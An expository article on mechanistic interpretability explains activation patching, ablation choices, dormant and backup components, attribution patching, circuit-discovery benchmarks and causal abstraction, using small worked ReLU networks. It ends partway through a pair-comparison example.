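# Activation patching, causal abstraction and inactive components in neural networks

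## Neural networks as causal systems, and the ways a component can be inactive

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its outputs, to work out how it produces those outputs. Its main experimental tool is intervention, in which researchers change a number partway through the computation and see how the output changes. The best-known intervention is activation patching, which replaces a value with one from a run on a different input. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such experiments justify the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm.

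Activation patching and causal abstraction both rely on a limited set of inputs, and much of the network may do nothing on any such set. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the idle part. Philosophers have had a version of the same debate, notably over Tim Maudlin's question of whether idle machinery can determine which computation a device performs.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

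A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, but the neuron's result, called its activation, changes with the input. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

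Two such neurons are enough to raise most of the problems in this subject. Take a network that receives a number x and computes

m = ReLU(x),  r = ReLU(x − 5),  y = m + 10r,

where m is the main unit, r is a rare unit and y is the output. At x = 3 the main unit has activation 3. The total inside r is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and so the output is 3.

Language models use a much larger design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. In each layer, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) compute results from the current lists and add them to the stream, so a token's list at any depth equals its initial encoding plus all additions so far.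 An attention head carries information between tokens by computing a weight for each token it reads from and adding a weighted mix of the information from those tokens. An MLP is a bank of neurons, often several thousand per layer, that processes each token separately.

A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and many researchers study directions in that space. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give one reason, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. "Component" therefore means any part of a network that someone can intervene on, whether a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space or a piece of a weight matrix.

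### A causal graph with nothing missing

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph of its behaviour. The nodes are inputs, activations and outputs, and an arrow runs from each number to the numbers computed from it. Someone studying a network has every variable and equation and can overwrite any of them, whereas an epidemiologist drawing a graph like this has to worry about unmeasured causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, which researchers can't measure or manipulate exactly.

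They define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, and these then determine the new output. For example, setting r to 1 at x = 3 means replacing ReLU(x − 5) with the constant 1, so the output becomes 3 + 10 = 13. An experimenter can make this change in one line of code, even though no input from 0 to 5 gives r = 1.

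Ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. Geiger and colleagues compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Because an activation must have some value, ablating a component always means substituting a value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on some other input. Even the mean can be a value that no input produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle and their mean is its centre.

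A component's measured importance can depend on where its substitute value comes from. Mueller and colleagues measure importance by the indirect effect, which is the output with the component at its natural value minus the output with the component set to another value. At x = 3, replacing m with 0 gives an indirect effect of 3 − 0 = 3. Replacing r with 0 gives 3 − 3 = 0, and a substitute taken from any input from 0 to 5 gives the same result because r is 0 on all of them. Replacing r with 1 gives 3 − 13 = −10, which is larger in magnitude than the effect of replacing m with 0.

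Geiger and colleagues point out that, in a sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, but they don't amount to understanding because nobody can take in billions of weights. Researchers therefore look for a smaller account, often a circuit, which is a subset of the components and connections that carries out some behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own. The dispute about r is over which smaller accounts may leave it out, since everyone accepts that it belongs in the full graph.

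Any such account explains a behaviour, which is usually given as a collection of examples. Barez and colleagues report that in one main line of circuit research, researchers define a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The studied inputs are the inputs on which the experiments are run. For the two-unit network, they will be the numbers from 0 to 5.

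### How a component comes to do nothing

A silent ReLU neuron has no effect because the MLP multiplies each neuron's row of outgoing weights by that neuron's activation before adding the row to the residual stream, and zero times any row is zero. The outgoing weight of r is 10, but the output at x = 3 would be 3 whatever that weight was. Small changes upstream also leave r silent, since its pre-activation is −2 at x = 3 and stays negative if x changes slightly.

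Weights can also be inactive when no neuron is silent. Suppose a layer receives two activations, a and b, which happen to be equal on all the studied inputs, and part of the layer's weight matrix computes 1,000 × (a − b). That part contributes nothing on those inputs, because the activations always lie on the line a = b and the weights read from the direction perpendicular to it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives both cases, the silent ReLU and the weights that read from an unused subspace, as ways for parameters to have no downstream effect on a given input. The second case is harder to detect, because no single number in the matrix need be zero and other parts of the same matrix may be active. An experiment can also easily activate these weights by accident. If it sets a to 0 and leaves b at 3, the activations are no longer on the line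 and the weights contribute −3,000.

### Never-firing, standby and causally unimportant components

We call a component inactive if it has no effect on the output for the inputs being studied. The term covers three conditions, which can hold separately or together.

A never-firing component has an activation that is zero, or at least constant, on all the studied inputs. The rare unit r is an example on inputs 0 to 5. Such components can be very common. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of ReLU language models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. These layers were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues could not tell whether the neurons were unable to fire or responded only to patterns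 too rare to appear in the sample. The recorded activations don't settle this, because a unit like r has the same activations on 0 to 5 as a unit that no input could ever switch on. The threshold at 5 is visible in the weights of a two-unit network, but in a deep network it is much harder to work out whether some input would produce a given state.

The usual term, "dead neuron", is ambiguous. According to *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), it has been used both for a neuron that is zero on every sampled input and for one that cannot become active again. That study found that neurons unused in a large batch can become active again, but that after some point early in training, further training makes no use of the neurons idle at that point. It tested this on the neurons idle at step 50,000 of a million.

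A neuron that is inactive on one token may still be active on others. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a ReLU model with 5,632 neurons per MLP and found that on average only 911 were active at once, though most of the 5,632 presumably fire on some token. A mild penalty on activity during training brought the average below 30 with essentially no loss of performance. Many recent models replace ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, which gives small negative values where ReLU gives zero. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests SiLU as the reason. In such models, checking for an exact zero is a poor way to tell whether a component matters. If r used SiLU, its activation at x = 3 would be about −0.24, and the weight of 10 would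 turn that into a noticeable −2.4.

A standby component is inactive in the normal run and takes over when another component is removed. The rare unit is not a standby component because it depends on x alone, so removing m does not switch it on. Suppose instead that the output were m + b, with b = ReLU(x − m). For positive x, the main unit m equals x, so b is 0. Setting m to 0 makes b equal x, which leaves the output unchanged. Without an intervention, b is 0 for every input.

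Real networks have something like this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads do not normally copy the name, but start to when an experimenter removes the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three main name movers shifts that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component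 in activation, in gradient and in the effect of removing it alone. An experimenter can distinguish the two only by removing the main components.

Many of the heads called "standby" backups are probably not silent in the normal run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer leads another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across model families, though it was incomplete and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually withdrew a main component's signal. The response of a backup that switches on should stay flat up to some point and then rise. Most of the components they tested responded linearly instead, and the most common type was already opposing the main component in the normal run. Removing the main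 component weakens that opposition, which looks like a backup switching on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way. In the other models, they chose components for a link to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions there may not generalise.

A component is causally unimportant on a given input if removing it would not change the output, whether or not it fires. For inputs from 0 to 5, this is true of both the rare unit and b. It is also true of a neuron that fires strongly but writes to a direction that no later layer reads. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish how strongly a piece of a weight matrix responds to the incoming activations from whether the output needs that piece, since later parts of the network may suppress a strong response before it affects the output. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into pieces, about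 10,000 of which ended up in use, and estimated that on average only 205 matter at any one position in a text.

### Whether an account of the network has to mention r

On the studied inputs, y = m reproduces the two-unit network without error. Above 5 it fails.

| x | m | r | Output y | Prediction without r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
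| 7 | 7 | 2 | 27 | 7 |

The shorter account makes no errors on inputs from 0 to 5, the range it was meant to cover, and every account of a large model has some such limit. *How to Think About Activation Patching* describes a model as "an enormous mass of different circuits", many of them too rare to matter on the vast majority of inputs. An explanation that included them all would be about as long as the network. The remaining question is whether a correct account of the network on 0 to 5 has to mention r.

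One answer is to leave r out, since it contributes nothing to the behaviour under study and a claim about 0 to 5 does not cover 6. A stricter answer, which Bushnaq and colleagues build into their method, is to omit components only if any combination of them can be removed, wholly or in part, without changing the output. The third answer is to count r as part of the mechanism even while it is inactive, because how a network works includes what it would do in other states. Gong and colleagues take a similar position on standby heads, concluding that causal explanations must account for the backups that matter once the main components fail.

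## Activation patching step by step

Researchers usually decide whether a component such as r belongs in a circuit by patching it. They take two inputs on which the network behaves differently, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and check how much of the difference in behaviour comes with it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the experiment into three runs:

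1. In the clean run, the model processes an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar input with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual.

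If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest.

The experiment also needs a metric, a single number that measures the behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. A common metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers then put the result on a standard scale:

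normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The metric can be the output of the two-unit network from the previous section, where y = m + 10r and r = ReLU(x − 5). In this example, the clean input is x = 2 and the corrupted input is x = 1.

| Run | m | r | y | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
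| Clean, x = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Corrupted, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| x = 1 with m patched | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1 |
| x = 1 with r patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0 |

Patching m restores everything and patching r restores nothing.

The choice of metric matters more in a real model. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that make that answer less likely. If "Paris" has a probability near zero in the corrupted run, such a component can hardly lower it further.

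In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to study how four language models handle Python code that contradicts its own comments or function names. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short functions, choosing changes that didn't alter the token count for any model, so that each position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other. They then patched the residual stream at each layer and token. When the models had to predict a function's output, the patches that shifted the answer were at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers and near the end of the prompt in late layers.

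### What the corrupted input controls for

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two pairs of prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that store the language. A component that detects a factual statement about a location has nearly the same activation on both landmark prompts, so patching it has little effect even if the model needs it to answer.

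Some earlier work corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, noise showed a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. The two methods also picked out different attention heads on the indirect-object task. With noise, one head that normally helps with that task appeared to harm it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

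### Noising and denoising

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results, for example in logic gates. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and patch only A.

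| Output | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing returns | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour is lost |
| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing is lost |

The same holds for B. An experimenter who patches one component at a time will therefore miss both inputs of an AND gate when denoising and both inputs of an OR gate when noising.

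The network with a standby unit, y = m + b with b = ReLU(x − m), acts like the OR gate. Noising m at x = 2 sets it to 1, but b then rises to ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the output stays at 2. Denoising m at x = 1 sets it to 2, which leaves b at 0 and raises the output to 2. By these tests, m is sufficient but not necessary. The rare unit r is neither, since patching it between x = 1 and x = 2 replaces 0 with 0 in both directions.

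Denoising can also miss components that a circuit needs, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

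### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component, so it can't show which path carried the effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching, which changes a component's value only along chosen paths. The rest of the network still receives the original value.

For example, let a = x, b = 2a and y = a + b. The output is 6 at x = 2 and 3 at x = 1. Copying a from the first run into the second restores the output to 6. If only the direct route from a to y receives the new value, the output is 2 + 2 = 4, a normalised effect of 1/3. If only the route through b receives it, the output is 1 + 4 = 5, an effect of 2/3. If y depended only on b, the direct route would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of the model, then moving to smaller ones, and using path patching last to test which components interact directly.

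### Attribution patching and what it misses

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) × gradient of the metric.

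The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. When the activation is a list of numbers, the product of the activation change and the gradient is a dot product. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, supplies the gradients for every component at once. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the rest of the network as linear. It is exact for m in the two-unit network, where the activation rises by 1 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is 1.

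Kramár and colleagues identify two common kinds of false negative, in which an important component gets a low score. One occurs when the current value is on a flat part of a function and the new value is not. This happens in the two-unit network if the experimenter patches r's pre-activation, x − 5, instead of its activation. Copying the pre-activation from the x = 7 run into the x = 1 run changes it from −4 to 2, which turns r on and raises the output by 20. But ReLU is flat at −4, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. In transformers the usual cause is the softmax, which turns an attention head's raw scores into weights and is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the computation that follows.

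The other false negative arises when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects don't cancel in every estimate.

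*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the remaining error to curvature in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ. Dividing its size by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Earlier fixes addressed curvature in the patched component itself, but Zhang and Wang found that this barely correlates with the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Adding the missing term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Doing so in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

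Their error bounds assume smooth functions, so they don't cover ReLU, and r illustrates the problem. At −4, the slope and curvature of ReLU are both 0, so a one-step correction adds nothing. Five steps from −4 to 2 would evaluate the gradient at −4, −2.8, −1.6, −0.4 and 0.8. Only the last point is above the threshold, so the estimate is 10 × 1.2 = 12, while the true effect is 20. This is better than an estimate of 0, but the experimenter needs an input such as x = 7 to know where the steps should end.

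### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Many studies patch in a more general value instead of one from a paired prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* found zero ablation noisy in practice, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's average as a built-in constant. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the variation around it.

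The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation of units involved in grammar. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, it was 0.541.

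Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a substitute value can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A resampled value, for instance, can lead the model to treat one input as if it were another. Their optimal ablation keeps spoofing low by using the constant

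a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is fixed at a,

where the loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. On the indirect-object task, the median component's optimal-ablation damage was 11% of its zero-ablation damage, 18% of its resample-ablation damage and 33% of its mean-ablation damage. Most of the damage that the older methods attributed to losing a component was therefore due to the stand-in value.

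The four methods are much easier to compare for a component that never fires. The table gives the stand-in value for r on inputs from 0 to 5, and for a second component whose activation is always 4.

| Ablation | Value given to r | Value given to the constant component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 4 |
| Resampled | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal | 0 | 4 |

All four ablations leave r unchanged. The optimal value for r is 0 because any other constant would shift every output away from the original. For the constant component, 4 is optimal because it reproduces the original model exactly, although other values could do equally well if later layers don't use the component. Only zero ablation changes this component, and any resulting damage would show that later layers depend on the 4, even though it is the same for every studied input.

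The table assumes that the mean and the resampled values come from the studied inputs. If the experimenter instead averaged r over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, its mean would be 15/11, or about 1.4. Mean ablation would add about 13.6 to the output for every input from 0 to 5, and r would look like one of the most important parts of the network. Nearly all of this apparent importance would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, because on those inputs r carries no information that ablation could delete.

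### Why a patch from the studied inputs leaves r at zero

Suppose a component has the value c on every studied input. Patching in its value from one of these inputs during an otherwise normal run on another replaces c with c, so every later activation and the output stay the same. The normalised effect is therefore exactly 0 for every pair of inputs and every metric, in either direction, and testing more pairs from the same range gives no new information.

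An input outside the range changes the result. With x = 7 as the clean input and x = 1 as the corrupted one, the outputs are 27 and 1. Patching m gives 7, a normalised effect of 6/26 or about 0.23. Patching r gives 1 + 20 = 21, an effect of 20/26 or about 0.77, so r now accounts for most of the difference.

Patching one component can also activate another that is otherwise inactive, even when both runs use studied inputs. For example, the weights from the previous section that compute 1,000 × (a − b) become active if a patch changes a but not b. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) discusses patches to single directions that may work through components normally inactive on the task.

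Researchers often prefer patches from real inputs because they set each component to a value it actually takes. This avoids some of the arbitrariness of zero ablation, but it also guarantees that r scores 0. Heimersheim and Nanda accept this limit, writing that claims based on activation patching cover only the chosen prompts.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* traced the best-known circuit found by patching, which GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

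The study used path patching to work backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Two classes, the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred before. The induction heads depend on a third class, which passes information from each token to the next. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. The last class contains the backup heads. Ordinary activation patching would have missed much of this. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads using swapped names and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers.

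To test the circuit, the study applied mean ablation to the heads outside it, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, F(C) for that of the circuit alone, and C∖K for the circuit with a set of heads K removed. The three tests were these:

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
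- **Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage. Random sets and whole classes gave small differences, but a search for bad cases found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
- **Minimality** requires every head v to make a difference once some set K is gone, as measured by |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head passed with a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low bar.

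The circuit was thus fairly faithful, clearly incomplete and minimal only in a weak sense, but it did suggest a way to make the model fail. Because the heads find the answer by detecting the repeated name, the study added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The explanation left out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were knocked out.

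These tests treat a standby unit differently from a unit that never fires. In the network y = m + b, the circuit {m} fails completeness because removing m empties the circuit, while the full network still works because of b. In y = m + 10r, the circuit {m} passes all the tests on inputs from 0 to 5. The larger circuit {m, r} fails minimality because removing r makes no difference, regardless of what else is removed, so the 2022 criteria require a circuit to leave r out on the studied inputs.

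### Automated circuit discovery and the MIB benchmark

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and most newer work automates the search. These methods usually treat the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. ACDC, an early method, tests the edges one by one and deletes those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Other methods learn a mask that sets how much of each edge's signal gets through, and training pushes most of the mask's values towards zero. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours, and the agent also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it wasn't trained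 on.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, and adds a small model trained to contain a known circuit. For a circuit C in a model N, faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. This is the normalised effect again, applied to a whole circuit. Each method supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is best. For the known circuit, the benchmark measures how well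 a method ranks true edges above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP with paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG with paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
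| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The CMD columns are for the indirect-object task. EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching won on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did badly on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit, even though EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge imperfectly predicts the effect of removing many. Paired inputs beat mean ablation on most tasks, but the benchmark ablates with paired inputs, which gives them an advantage.

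Results have improved quickly since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team did well on CMD, partly by dropping edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data.

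The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) currently leads the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a single ranking of components by choosing a random circuit size at each training step and adjusting the ranking so that the top components preserve the behaviour at that size. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is odd for an explanation of the model. Arora and colleagues also point out that large circuits dominate the score, and that a random ranking scores about 0.25 only because the largest circuit is the whole model. On their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight, the older integrated-gradients approach scores close to their method and sometimes higher.

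The way a circuit is run during evaluation can matter as much as the method used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task. Some evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that ACDC selected.

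Choosing between candidate circuits by their faithfulness scores can also select the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same discovery method, on held-out tests of behaviour. With resample ablation, the circuit that did worse on these tests had the better faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. The rate was highest for EAP-IG.

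## Causal abstraction: when a network counts as running an algorithm

A circuit is a list of parts, and even a faithful circuit doesn't specify what its parts compute. The claim that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and copies the other one goes beyond a list of 26 attention heads, since another network could follow the same steps with different parts. In the theory of causal abstraction, a network runs an algorithm, roughly, if every possible change to the algorithm's intermediate values has a counterpart in the network, and matching changes have matching results.

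Matching outputs alone would not show which algorithm a network runs, because two programs can sort a list equally well by different methods. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to answer the older philosophical question of when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they require the causal relations among the system's parts to mirror those in the computation, and they use the mathematics of causal abstraction to specify what counts as mirroring.

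### Two causal models and a translation

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model M = (V, F) consists of variables V and their mechanisms F. Run(M) is the list of all the variables' values after applying the mechanisms in order, from the inputs to the output. M_i is the model after an intervention i, and Run(M_i) is the list of values it produces.

Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level model, here the algorithm. A translation between them has two parts. The map τ turns a state of L into a state of H, and the map ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Both maps can be partial, which means that some states and interventions of the network may have no translation. They must be surjective, so nothing in the algorithm lacks a counterpart in the network. H is an exact transformation of L if

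τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω translates.

The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. An exact transformation gives the same answer by both routes every time. (The full definition also requires ω to preserve order, so that an intervention that adds to another in the network cannot translate into one that fixes less in the algorithm.)

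This still leaves a lot of freedom, because τ may mix all of the network's variables together. Constructive abstraction is stricter. Geiger and colleagues build it from an alignment, which has two ingredients:

- a partition of the network's variables into separate cells, with one cell Π_X for each variable X of the algorithm and possibly a leftover cell for variables that match nothing in it;
- a map π_X for each X, which turns the values in the cell Π_X into a value of X.

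These maps determine τ and ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω, where the interventions fix whole cells other than the leftover one. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to dropping the leftover variables, merging each remaining cell into a single variable, and merging values that correspond to the same value in the algorithm.

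Dropping a variable in this sense means connecting its inputs directly to whatever used its output, so a dropped variable is not necessarily idle and may carry the entire signal.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a small network for a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

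An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Write [S] for 1 if the statement S is true and 0 if it is false. With inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, the algorithm is

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂],  B₂ = [A₃ = A₄],  C = [B₁ = B₂].

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

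k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),  k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),  k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂),  k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is the absolute difference between the first two inputs, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ is the same for the second pair. Each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and the output is ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)). If both are 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If only one of them is 1, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The minus signs on the last two weights are essential, because with +0.99 two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no".

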